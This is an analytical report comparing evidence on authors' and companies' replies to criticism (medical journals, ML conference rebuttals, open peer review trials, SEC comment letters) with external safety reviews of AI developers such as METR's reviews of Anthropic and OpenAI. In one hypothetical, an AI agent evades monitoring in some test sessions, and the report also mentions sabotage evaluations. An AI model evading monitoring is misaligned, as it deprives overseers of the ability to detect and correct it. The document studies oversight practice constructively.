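The editors and 85% of the critics also rated how fully each reply dealt with the criticism, giving 1 for a full answer, 2 for a partial one and 3 for none. Severe criticisms received neither better nor worse replies than mild ones. The editors' ratings averaged 1.4 and the critics' 2.3, a large difference, and it's hard to say who was right. Editors may be inclined to think well of papers that a journal has published, and critics like to be proved right. METR and OpenAI disagreed in the same way over whether OpenAI had carried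 out METR's sixth urgent recommendation on gpt-oss.

In *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, an editorial on the BMJ study, Schriger and Altman (2010) wrote that the few earlier studies had also found post-publication review inadequate.

*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider sample, the 15 highest-ranked journals in each of 22 fields. Of these 330 journals, 123 (37%) offered no way to publish a criticism of a paper. Many of the others set tight limits. The *New England Journal of Medicine* limited letters to 175 words, and *The Lancet* gave critics two weeks to submit one. In a sample of 2,066 articles from 2018, all from journals that accept criticism, the researchers found published critiques of only 39.

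Those 39 articles had attracted 58 critiques, and the authors replied to 44 (76%). In 41 of the 44 replies, they said their core claims were unchanged. Four replies contained new analyses and two contained new data. Two of the 58 critiques led to a correction.

The authors may often have been right to defend their conclusions, and Hardwicke and colleagues did not try to judge whether they were. Most of the critiques disputed the interpretation of results, and 51 of the 58 offered no data or analysis of their own, perhaps because few of the original authors had shared their data. Authors will seldom have to withdraw a claim because of a 250-word letter of that kind. But when authors maintain in 93% of replies that their conclusions stand, a reader can't use that statement to tell whether a paper is sound or its authors are just being stubborn.

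### The COMPare project

Weak replies are easier to interpret when the criticism is clearly correct. The COMPare project, run from Oxford, came close to meeting that condition by sending nearly identical letters about an error that anyone could check.

Researchers running a clinical trial should register in advance which outcomes they will measure. Otherwise they could measure 20 things, find that one improved by luck, and report only that one. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug would pass about one test in 20. Under the CONSORT guidelines, researchers may change their outcomes after the trial starts but must declare the change in the paper.

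*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. In 58 trials (87%), there were undisclosed differences between the registered and reported outcomes. The team wrote to the relevant journal about each of these trials, listing the discrepancies without commenting on motives or harm to patients.

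The journals published 23 of these 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected all 31 that they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days, and the other two journals published all seven of theirs online.

| | Published criticisms | Authors replied | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ comments, 2005–2007 | 105 papers | 47 (45%) | Not counted |
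| Hardwicke and colleagues | 58 critiques | 44 (76%) | 2 |
| Goldacre and colleagues | 23 letters | 20 (87%) | 1 |

Authors seem more willing to reply to a formal letter than to an online comment. All 16 teams replied to letters about their papers in *The Lancet*, and Hardwicke and colleagues found more replies to letters than to web comments. So developers might reply more often if reviews appeared somewhere prominent, such as beside the system card.

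In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that nearly all of the 20 replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. One team wrote that its methods section made clear that doctor-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the paper called it the "co-primary outcome". A second team blamed the word limit for not fully reporting two of its three main outcomes, although the same paper reported 16 unplanned outcomes. Another defended its sample size, which the letter had not mentioned. Several pointed out that trials are hard to run, or said that they had no motive to mislead anyone.

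Eight teams admitted to a specific discrepancy, but six of them added caveats or further problematic statements. A few more apologised for the wrong thing, saying they should have updated the registry afterwards to match the paper. Only one of the 58 trials received a correction.

The COMPare team was judging replies to its own criticism, so its judgments call for some caution. A few of the disputes were also less clear-cut, such as one team's objection to COMPare counting the same measurement at several dates as separate outcomes. But much of the argument was about what the registry and the paper said, which readers could check. Feedback on COMPare's published data also revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies, and the COMPare team acknowledged both.

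Goldacre and colleagues consider whether the authors misunderstood the rules, knew them and were protecting their reputations, or hadn't bothered to learn them because they expected only one round of public criticism. The last explanation seems plausible given what happened next. COMPare wrote back to correct every inaccurate statement, but *The Lancet* published only two of its rejoinders, and the BMJ and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted rejoinders only as online comments. Most authors' replies therefore went unanswered in print. This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that a reply can mislead when the critic has no way to answer it.

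In a more encouraging case, researchers' replies were better than the letters they answered. *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns* (Wiebe, Flynn and Branas, 2017) examined 24 letters about research on keeping a gun at home, along with six replies from the researchers. Of the letters, 30% contained no scientific discussion and 17% attacked the researchers' character. The replies addressed every question and criticism, and none was abusive. But six replies is a tiny sample, and two of the study's three authors had written replies of this kind themselves. A letter about someone's gun is also easier to answer than a safety review from METR.

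### Whether replies change the reviewers' minds

Journals print letters about a paper after publishing it, but at computer science conferences, authors reply to reviewers before the conference decides whether to accept the paper. Reviewers score the paper, the authors respond, and the reviewers may then change their scores. Conferences call the response a rebuttal, whether or not it disputes the review.

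*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared review scores before and after the replies at ACL 2018, a major conference on language technology. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) did the same for two years of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

| | Reviews compared | Score unchanged | Score raised | Score lowered |
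|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 75% | 23% | 1% |

At ACL the rises and falls cancelled out, and the average score was 3.17 out of 6 both before and after the replies. Gao and colleagues then tried to predict which reviewers would change their scores. On a measure where 1 is perfect, always guessing "no change" scored 0.30. A model given only features of the reply's text, such as length, politeness and specificity, scored 0.34. A model given only the reviewers' scores reached 0.53, and adding the text features raised this to 0.54. The strongest predictor was how far a reviewer's score was from the other reviewers' scores, because reviewers tended to move towards the group.

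These were crude measures of a reply, so the model may not have captured the arguments that persuaded people. The text also mattered more for borderline papers, where specific and convincing replies were associated with higher scores. Still, a reviewer who changes a score after reading a reply may instead be responding to the other reviewers, whose opinions became visible at the same stage.

ICLR reviewers raised their scores far more often than they lowered them. ICLR publishes the whole exchange and lets the two sides go back and forth, but it also differs from ACL in subject, scoring scale and the years covered, so the increases can't be attributed to publication. The discussion itself may help, since conversations in 2025 averaged 2.2 turns where the score rose and 1.5 where it stayed the same.

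A few changed scores can matter a great deal when most papers are rejected. ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, and nearly 20% of the papers that ranked in the top 30% before the replies fell below it afterwards. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025) call the reply stage decisive and say that prompt, substantive discussion often outweighs a reviewer's initial doubts.

At ICLR 2025, authors took part in the discussion for 96% of the reviews whose scores rose but only 66% of those whose scores stayed the same. This gap probably overstates the effect of replying, because authors put more effort into replies when they think they have a chance of raising the score. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) has the same problem. Scores rose after about 18% of rebuttals, and longer replies did much better than short ones, but the authors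 who wrote longer replies may have had better papers.

There are no comparable figures from ICLR's next round. Someone leaked the identities of many authors and reviewers during the discussion period, and threats and harassment followed. The organisers responded by resetting every score to its value before the replies (ICLR, 2026).

Reviewers might keep their scores because they are stubborn or because the replies are weak, and counting scores can't show which. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial to find out, described in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. They tested for anchoring, where people adjust too little from their first estimate.

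The 108 participants, all computer science researchers, reviewed the same invented paper, whose main result was in an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the paper's method improved a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other group saw a frozen frame, in which the score rose only to 2.23. After this second group had reviewed the paper, the experimenters falsely told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, then showed them the full animation and let them change their review scores.

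Before the correction, the second group rated the paper's evaluation lower than the control group did. Afterwards, the two groups' ratings did not detectably differ. If anchoring had been strong, the second group's ratings should have stayed lower.

So reviewers can change their minds, at least when the new evidence is clear and doesn't arise from a mistake by the authors. A trial of this size could have missed a small effect. The participants also had no colleagues to agree with and no published verdict to defend, whereas METR would have to revise a judgement in public. But the result makes stubbornness a less likely explanation for the unchanged scores, and real replies rarely contain anything as decisive as a corrected graph.

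Gao and colleagues rated authors' answers to about 300 reviewer criticisms. The weakest answers were mostly polite, agreed with the reviewer and promised to try the suggestion in the final version. The strongest gave figures and line numbers and often disagreed, explaining why a request was hard to meet or beyond the scope of the work. By that standard, a developer's statement that it largely agrees with a review is a poor sign unless details follow.

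### What authors change, and what they only promise

Authors act on most of what reviewers ask while a journal is still considering their paper. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* examined manuscripts that journals later accepted. Authors made changes in response to 1,080 reviewer comments, 82% of those that called for an answer. When they declined, they gave a reason 78% of the time. OpenAI turned down 11 recommendations on gpt-oss and published a reason for only three of them.

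The requests that authors accepted tended to be the easy ones.

| What the reviewer asked for | Comments | Authors made changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better reporting of statistics | 28 | 100% |
| Discussion of the study's limitations | 37 | 97% |
| Rewording | 113 | 94% |
| A response to problems with the method | 31 | 52% |
| Other or additional analyses | 43 | 37% |

This is close to what the sceptics predict, since authors made nearly all the requested changes to the text but far fewer of the requested analyses. They weren't necessarily being evasive, because reviewers sometimes ask for analyses that would add nothing, and authors nearly always explained why they had refused. But a reader who saw only the 82% figure would overestimate how much reviewers had changed the research.

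Conference authors also promise to make changes after acceptance. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to compare authors' promises at ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024 with the final papers. About 25% of the promised changes were missing, and new experiments were among those most often missing. The models may have overlooked some changes or misread some promises, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

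The ICLR promises and the papers were public, so anyone could have compared them, yet authors still left many promises unfulfilled. Chen and Gurevych point out that no systematic procedure exists for checking. Publishing a developer's promises therefore won't hold it to them unless somebody compares them with what it did. AI has at least made this easier to do at scale.

One machine learning conference has tried having AI agents test authors' replies as well, which most journals do not do. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes the design. The researchers first prepare a fixed record that links each finding to the authors' reply and to any revised files. An agent uses that record to test the authors' explanation against the code and data. A second agent reviews the evidence and recommends closing the issue or keeping it open,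 and human reviewers decide. If the authors turn out to be right, the finding is removed.

### Journals that publish the whole exchange

Some journals now publish the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies together with the paper. *Nature* made this optional in 2020 and in June 2025 extended it to all newly submitted research papers it publishes. Reviewers stay anonymous unless they choose to give their names. ICML, another machine learning conference, published the reviews of every paper it accepted in 2025, and those of rejected papers if the authors agreed.

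Readers of these files can see what the reviewers asked for and what the authors did about it. They can't see this when a developer silently revises a risk report. But *Nature* publishes only the exchanges that ended in acceptance, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that authors nearly always satisfy their reviewers. ICLR avoids this by publishing the reviews and replies for rejected papers too.

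The journal *eLife* has gone furthest. In 2023 it stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. Its editors choose which papers to send to reviewers, and *eLife* publishes all of those with the reviews, a short assessment by the editors and reviewers, and any reply from the authors. The assessment uses a fixed set of words for the strength of the evidence, such as "convincing", "solid" or "incomplete". The authors can leave the paper unrevised, but the assessment stays beside it.

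*eLife*'s publishing model is the closest one for a developer's risk report, because neither *eLife*'s reviewers nor METR can stop publication. METR's ratings of each claim in Anthropic's sabotage report also resemble *eLife*'s assessments. The important difference is that authors at *eLife* can't veto or redact the assessment. They also can't publish a reply without the review it answers, so readers don't have to rely on the authors' summary of the criticism.

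### How far this applies to AI developers

The main difference between journal review and external review of AI is that an editor can refuse a paper, whereas a developer publishes its own report. In the studies above, authors made changes in response to 82% of comments before acceptance, but only two of 58 critiques of published papers led to a correction. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many of the earlier comments were about wording and a published paper has already passed one review. But the gap is very large, and authors' incentives explain much of it, since they need the editor's approval only before publication. Unless a developer has to satisfy the reviewer to get something it wants, its replies will probably resemble the ones authors write after publication more than the ones they write before acceptance.

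Readers are also less able to check a developer's reply. COMPare's critics and readers could compare a paper with a public registry, and inaccurate replies still went largely uncorrected in print. The logs, training data and internal surveys that METR writes about belong to the developer, so an inaccurate reply about them might never be discovered unless the reviewer still had access and permission to publish.

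In other ways, developers are under more pressure than trial teams to reply well. A trial team may never hear from the same critic again, but METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025 and can quote an earlier reply in its next review. METR also isn't limited to 175 words, so it can explain a criticism fully enough that readers would notice if the developer answered a weaker version.

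A developer can also fix some problems that a trial team can't. Researchers who admit after a trial that they chose their outcomes badly may have to give up their main result, so they have a strong reason to insist that nothing has changed. A developer that admits to a gap in its monitoring can close the gap and keep selling its model. Admitting that the evidence for a safety claim is weak is harder, because the developer may have nothing better to offer, as with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Replies to criticism of weak evidence are therefore the most likely to resemble the letters that COMPare received.

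## Does publishing the exchange make reviewers less candid?

A reviewer who expects the developer to reply in public might leave out the harshest criticism or turn down the job. Medical journals began testing this on their own reviewers in the 1990s and found that reviews softened little, though some reviewers did decline to review. AI safety reviewers depend far more on the people they criticise, so these results apply only partly to them.

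"Open peer review" covers two changes. In the first, which *The present and future of peer review* calls "transparent review", the journal publishes the reviewers' comments, the authors' responses and the editors' decision letters. In the second, signed review, the authors learn who reviewed their paper. A journal can adopt either without the other, for example by publishing reports without naming the reviewers.

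An AI developer nearly always knows who its reviewer is, because the two have signed a contract. The public usually knows too. One exception is the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to identify them. For most AI reviews, the question is therefore how a reviewer behaves when the developer already knows its name and the public will read its work.

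### Two trials at the BMJ

The first trial, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999), used 125 consecutive papers that the BMJ sent out for review in early 1998. Each paper went to two reviewers. The researchers picked one at random and asked to share that reviewer's name with the paper's authors, while the other stayed anonymous. Two editors, who didn't know which reviewer was which, then scored both reviews from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as how well the reviewer had backed up each comment.

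The named reviewers averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06, and both groups spent about the same time reviewing. But 35% of the people asked to give their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant. Nine of the 44 who declined in the named group said their main reason was opposition to open review.

Named reviewers in the trial may also have been more lenient. They recommended publication 56% of the time, compared with 47% for anonymous reviewers. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small trial, but van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledged that openness might make reviewers less critical.

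The second trial is closer to the situation in AI. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) could test the effect of publication separately because BMJ authors already routinely learned their reviewers' names when the trial began in November 1999. The trial had usable results for 471 papers. After reviewers agreed to take part but before they started work, the researchers told roughly half of them that their signed reports might appear on the BMJ's website. When the BMJ published one of these papers, it posted the review with the original manuscript and the authors' account of their changes, which is close to the exchange that supporters want AI developers to publish.

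Editors gave the reviews written for possible publication an average of 3.40, and the others 3.36. Given the uncertainty in that difference, the prospect of publication is unlikely to have lowered quality by more than about a tenth of a point. Reviewers writing for possible publication spent 182 minutes on the review, 25 minutes longer than the rest. They were also slightly more likely to recommend acceptance, though this could be chance.

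### When reviewers can publish without a name

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) covers a much larger sample of 18,525 reviews at five Elsevier journals. During a pilot that ended in 2017, these journals published the reviewers' reports on every paper they accepted. Reviewers could not opt out but could choose whether to add their names.

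In the pilot, publishing reports had no detectable effect on whether people agreed to review, once Bravo and colleagues allowed for a decline that was already under way. The share of invited reviewers who agreed fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it, but the journals were sending out more and more invitations, and willingness was already falling each year. Five similar journals that published no reports saw the same decline. Publication also had no clear overall effect on recommendations, the time reviewers took or the tone of their reports.

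| | What changed for reviewers | Did not agree to review | Quality score | Recommended publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1998 | Authors learn the name | 35% v 23% | 3.09 v 3.06 | 56% v 47% |
| BMJ, 1999–2000 | Signed report may go online | About 55% in both groups | 3.40 v 3.36 | 62% v 57% |
| Five Elsevier journals | Report published, name optional | 69% v 56%, explained by the trend | Not scored | No clear overall effect |

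Reviewers who were neither professors nor had a doctorate did become more lenient. Based on the paper's statistical model, their odds of giving a more favourable recommendation were nearly twice as high during the pilot. Bravo and colleagues call the effect minor, and it may partly reflect which people in this group agreed to review. But these reviewers were probably younger or non-academic, and people with less standing might well be the first to soften their reviews.

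Only 8.1% of reviewers let the journals print their names, and those who did gave noticeably more positive recommendations. Reviewers made this choice after finishing the review, so those who liked the paper probably gave their names because they had nothing to fear. Bravo and colleagues suspect that the rest wanted protection from retaliation, and conclude that open review works at least when reviewers can stay anonymous. Unlike these reviewers, METR and Apollo Research can't decide whether to sign a review after writing it.

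Later reviews of the evidence mostly agree that naming reviewers doesn't lower the quality of their reviews. *The academic impact of Open Science* covers eight articles on the question and finds neutral to positive empirical results. One of the positive results comes from a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, where 245 of 322 reviewers (76%) agreed to sign. Their signed reports scored 5.5% higher than unsigned ones, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. But *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* adds that the signed reviews were more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. The courtesy is harmless, but the greater readiness to recommend publication may be a problem.

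Naming reviewers seems to deter some of them from reviewing and may make the rest a little kinder, while publishing the text has much less effect. This somewhat favors publishing AI reviews, since the reviewers have already given up anonymity.

### What the trials leave out

The second BMJ trial can't show how many people publication deterred. Of the 1,039 people the BMJ approached, 55% declined, but the researchers had no normal refusal rate to compare with that figure, and everyone who declined did so before learning whether their own report might go online. Most of the first-choice reviewers who declined either said they were too busy or never answered. Everyone who took part had agreed knowing that publication was possible, so the people most likely to soften a public review may have stayed away.

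The BMJ also posted reviews only for accepted papers, which were 50 of the 225 in the publication group. A reviewer who thought a paper was hopeless could expect the report to stay private if the editors agreed and rejected it. The Elsevier journals had the same rule. Both studies therefore provide the least evidence about the most damning reviews, which in AI are the ones the public most needs to see.

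A third difficulty is that the quality score measures a review's content and tone but not its accuracy, as Van Rooyen and colleagues point out. A reviewer could leave out the most serious criticism, write carefully about smaller ones and still score well. Reviewers' recommendations are a better guide to whether they soften their criticism. In both BMJ trials the recommendations leaned slightly towards leniency, but the evidence was inconclusive.

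### What AI reviewers stand to lose

A journal can cope with refusals because it has other people to ask. The BMJ's editors picked four candidates for each paper. Suppose only two organisations have the skills to review a particular model, and each decides independently whether to do it. If each has a 23% chance of refusing, the rate among the anonymous BMJ reviewers, the chance that both refuse is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%. If each has a 35% chance of refusing, it is about 12%.

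Outright refusal to review may be rarer in AI, though, because evaluators can't do much of their work without access to the companies. The greater worry is therefore that they will soften their criticism. A medical researcher who offends an author still has a laboratory and a salary, but an evaluator that offends a developer may lose its next chance to test an unreleased model.

Developers also choose their reviewers, and could easily favour lenient ones without realising it. In the first BMJ trial, authors scored reviews before hearing whether the journal would take their paper. They gave reviews that recommended publication an average of 3.20 and reviews that recommended rejection 2.65, while editors scored the two kinds almost equally (3.14 and 3.04). If authors had chosen their next reviewers by these scores, they would have favoured the lenient ones while believing they were choosing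 on merit.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) judge independence partly by whether evaluators can publish without restriction and run hostile tests without risking access to the resources they need. They draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This is evidence about who holds power over evaluations, but Adan and colleagues did not look for findings that evaluators had suppressed, which would be much harder to detect.

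Some of this dependence is written into the terms of publication. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its gpt-oss post. Its report on GPT-5 also went through a publication review, which METR says left its conclusions unchanged. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers can't tell from the summary which words came from Anthropic.

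The Future of Life Institute asked companies in its 2025 survey which publication arrangements applied to their outside evaluators.

| Developer | Answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluators may publish freely about a released model. Results from testing before release need prior approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes in the system card |
| Zhipu AI | Ticked four arrangements, ranging from publication without approval to publication by the company after possible redactions |
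| xAI | Commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release |

An evaluator with no agreement has more freedom to publish than one who tested the model early, but it sees less and finds out later. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models can also lose access or face legal threats. The survey let companies tick several boxes, because terms can differ between evaluators, and asked them to explain. OpenAI's answer is the most informative. Zhipu didn't explain its answer, so readers can't tell how freely any particular evaluator could write.

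Social ties can also make reviewers less candid, even if they don't fear losing access. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

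Still, METR has continued to criticise Anthropic in public. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR published a review, which Anthropic had the right to redact, saying that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A reviewer anxious to please would probably have stated such a serious finding more vaguely. But readers see only the criticisms that are published, and a smaller evaluator hoping for its first contract may be more cautious than METR about criticising a developer.

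### Conditions meant to protect reviewers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to write down what reviewers need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks developers to:

- leave evaluators with full editorial control, and never make payment depend on what they find
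- embed several organisations, and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees
- limit redactions in time, and to purposes such as intellectual property, privacy and security
- protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, including from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding

Having several organisations evaluate the same safeguards encourages candour, because one that leaves out a serious weakness will look careless or timid if another reports it. This works less well if the evaluators share funders, staff and friends. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members are closely tied to one another and to the AI industry. For example, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum.

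The letter recommends AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer but not whether they recently left or hope to join. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, which is more than the checklist required. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties too, and *PNAS* covers the previous 48 months.

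Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access, because the pressure comes from wanting to be invited to the next evaluation and the checklist describes only the current one. The Forum's letter goes further and opposes retaliation in general, but the protections it names concern lawsuits and funding. A developer that doesn't invite a critic back can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted different expertise this year.

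The contract could deal with part of this before the first review begins. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to settle access rights in advance, so that a developer can't restrict access once a reviewer finds something worrying. A contract covering, say, the next three models would extend the same protection to later reviews. The reviewer could then publish a harsh review of the first model without risking access to the second, though it might still worry about the fourth.

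### Could a public rebuttal frighten reviewers?

The journal studies offer little direct evidence on whether publishing a developer's replies makes reviewers less candid. BMJ authors could answer their reviewers, but they had roughly the same standing as the reviewers and no publicity department. A large developer holds most of the evidence and can put its rebuttal in front of far more people than will read the review.

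Suppose a reviewer finds that an AI agent evaded monitoring in 3 of the 40 sessions in which it had an opportunity, or 7.5%. The developer redacts the 40 as confidential, then replies that evasion occurred in 3 of 10,000 sessions, or 0.03%. Both figures are correct, but readers will think the reviewer exaggerated, and the reviewer can't explain why the second figure is misleading without revealing the redacted number. After that, the reviewer may leave a similar finding out of its next report.

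Giving reviewers a right to answer the developer's rebuttal would help here only if they were also allowed to use the evidence. The simplest rule would be that a developer can't rely on a confidential fact in its rebuttal, or dispute a claim whose support it has redacted, unless it lets the reviewer disclose enough to answer. The reviewer would also need somewhere to publish the answer. Under OpenAI's terms, the reviewer couldn't insist on publishing it in the system card, even if the rebuttal appeared there.

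Some fear of rebuttal is useful. The BMJ reviewers who expected publication spent 25 minutes longer on their reviews, and a safety reviewer who expects a hostile answer will probably check the figures again. But this fear discourages claims that are hard to prove as well as claims that are wrong. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold was a judgement made under uncertainty, as early warnings nearly always are. Reviewers could protect such claims by stating how confident they are and what evidence would change their minds, which would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a warning just because it is unproven.

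A rejoinder doesn't help a reviewer whom the developer stops inviting, but publishing the exchange may offer that reviewer a little protection. If an evaluator publishes serious criticism in October and is no longer invited by spring, a journalist can ask the developer why, which nobody outside would know to do if the criticism had stayed private.

Rejoinders also take time, and evaluators are short of staff. Van Rooyen and colleagues worried that open review would make reviewing feel more arduous when willing reviewers were already the scarcest part of the system. Limiting evaluators to one optional rejoinder per reply would keep the burden small.

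None of these studies tested publishing working conversations. Reviewers at the BMJ and Elsevier journals knew that readers might see their finished reports, but they could still think freely in private notes. Anthropic might have hesitated to volunteer the flaws in its SHADE-Arena experiments if it had known its messages to METR would be published. The journal evidence supports publishing the finished review, the reply and any rejoinder, but it gives no reason to publish the messages that led to them.

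## Do organisations change their conduct when their replies are public?

Public companies, government agencies, audit firms, hospitals and social media platforms all have to answer criticism, and they can change what they do, whereas a journal author who answers a critic well has usually changed only a text. Five arrangements for such replies by organisations have run long enough to leave a record. For one of them, an American financial regulator's letters to companies, researchers have compared reviews that stayed private with reviews that became public.

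### The SEC's letters to companies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks whether companies that sell shares to the public give investors accurate information. By law its staff must review every such company at least once every three years. If they think a filing is wrong or incomplete, they send a comment letter and usually expect an answer within ten business days. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the company generally answers each comment in writing and amends the filing if necessary, and the staff may then write again. The SEC publishes the whole correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends.

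Outsiders once had to file a freedom of information request to see the SEC's letters to companies about their filings, and the companies' replies. In June 2004 the SEC announced that it would publish both for filings made after 1 August, and it released the first batch in May 2005. The accounting rules stayed the same, but many more people could now read the replies.

Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019), in *The effect of enforcement transparency*, used this change to test whether publication matters. They collected letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013, and obtained the private ones through information requests. They measured how strongly a company's share price moved when it announced surprising profits, because investors react more to figures they trust. They compared this reaction in the 360 days before each review started and the 360 days after, then compared the change for public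 reviews with the change for private ones.

Share prices reacted about 10% more strongly to company announcements after public reviews, according to the researchers' summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. An announcement that would once have moved the shares by 2% now moved them by 2.2%. The researchers found no clear change after private reviews. The effect of public reviews lasted two years on average but was modest. In one version of the calculation, the increase is closer to 7%. By comparison, another study found that the reaction weakens by about 56% after a company corrects serious errors in its accounts.

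Share prices reflect what investors believe, so Duro and colleagues also looked at the companies' accounts. After public reviews, companies explained their results at greater length and were less likely to have to correct them later. They also relied less on discretionary accruals, which are estimates that managers can adjust to flatter profits, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Those accruals had grown after private reviews but did not grow after public ones. Publication may therefore have done more to stop reporting from getting worse than to improve it.

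Some of the change came while the review was still open, before investors could read the letters. Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, received a letter from the SEC about subprime mortgages on 27 September 2007. It added detail about its mortgage losses to a report it filed on 10 October, though the mortgages themselves were no better. The bank was slow to answer the SEC directly. According to Audit Analytics, a data company that tracks these letters, it replied to questions about its derivatives on 31 January 2008, with significant parts redacted, and never answered the next letter.

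### Why the SEC's letters might work

The reviewers changed their behaviour too. Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian tracked how SEC staff used the database of company filings (*Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort*, Duke FinReg Blog, 2024). Once the letters were public, staff opened more filings, read more of the documents in each one and finished reviews sooner. Hutton, Shu and Zheng, in *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement* (2020), found that the SEC also became more likely to write to companies that later had to correct their accounts. Before the letters were public, the SEC had sent fewer of them to companies that gave heavily to political campaigns, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

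Companies may therefore have improved their accounts because investors were reading the letters, or because the SEC was doing a better job. Duro and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations. The effect was stronger at companies with large long-term investors, who have the most reason to read the letters, but those investors might also have made the SEC's staff more careful.

Shareholders' lawyers also read the published letters. Hutton and colleagues looked only at the years after publication began and compared lawsuits filed before and after the relevant letters appeared. Courts were less likely to dismiss the later suits, and the settlements were larger. This supports developers' worry that a candid reply creates legal risk, although for shareholders it meant their lawyers were bringing better cases.

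The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the main difficulty for these studies, because it tightened financial reporting just before the SEC changed its policy. The private reviews mostly come from earlier years than the public ones, so the Act could explain some of the difference. Duro and colleagues compared private reviews from before and after the Act and found little difference in their characteristics. Hutton and colleagues also checked the SEC's formal investigations, which stayed secret throughout. After 2004, shareholder suits and comment letters increasingly involved the same companies, but the overlap between suits and secret investigations did not grow. Publication itself therefore probably had an effect, at least on which companies faced lawsuits.

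Even so, this evidence doesn't show what publication would do without a regulator behind it. The SEC can hold up a company's sale of new shares until the company has settled every comment. Publication strengthened a process the SEC could already enforce, whereas reviewers like METR have no comparable power over a developer.

Because the SEC publishes its letters and the companies' replies together, no company in the sample had its criticism published and its reply kept private. The SEC studies therefore can't separate the effect of publishing replies from the effect of publishing criticism. This matters for AI developers because METR already publishes many of its criticisms, so the remaining question is whether publishing the replies as well would change developers' conduct.

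### Better accounts or better conduct?

Companies can also respond by shifting the problem to areas the reviewer is less likely to examine. *The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) compared companies that had received SEC comment letters with similar companies that had not. After a letter, companies manipulated their accruals less. But they made more use of business decisions that SEC reviewers rarely question to raise reported profits, such as postponing research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Total manipulation did not change significantly.

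The study compares companies with and without letters, so it doesn't show whether publication caused the switch. Its results do illustrate how a reviewer could record a success while the overall problem stayed the same. A developer might similarly fix its monitoring of the coding agent that a reviewer tested by diverting effort from an agent that nobody had tested.

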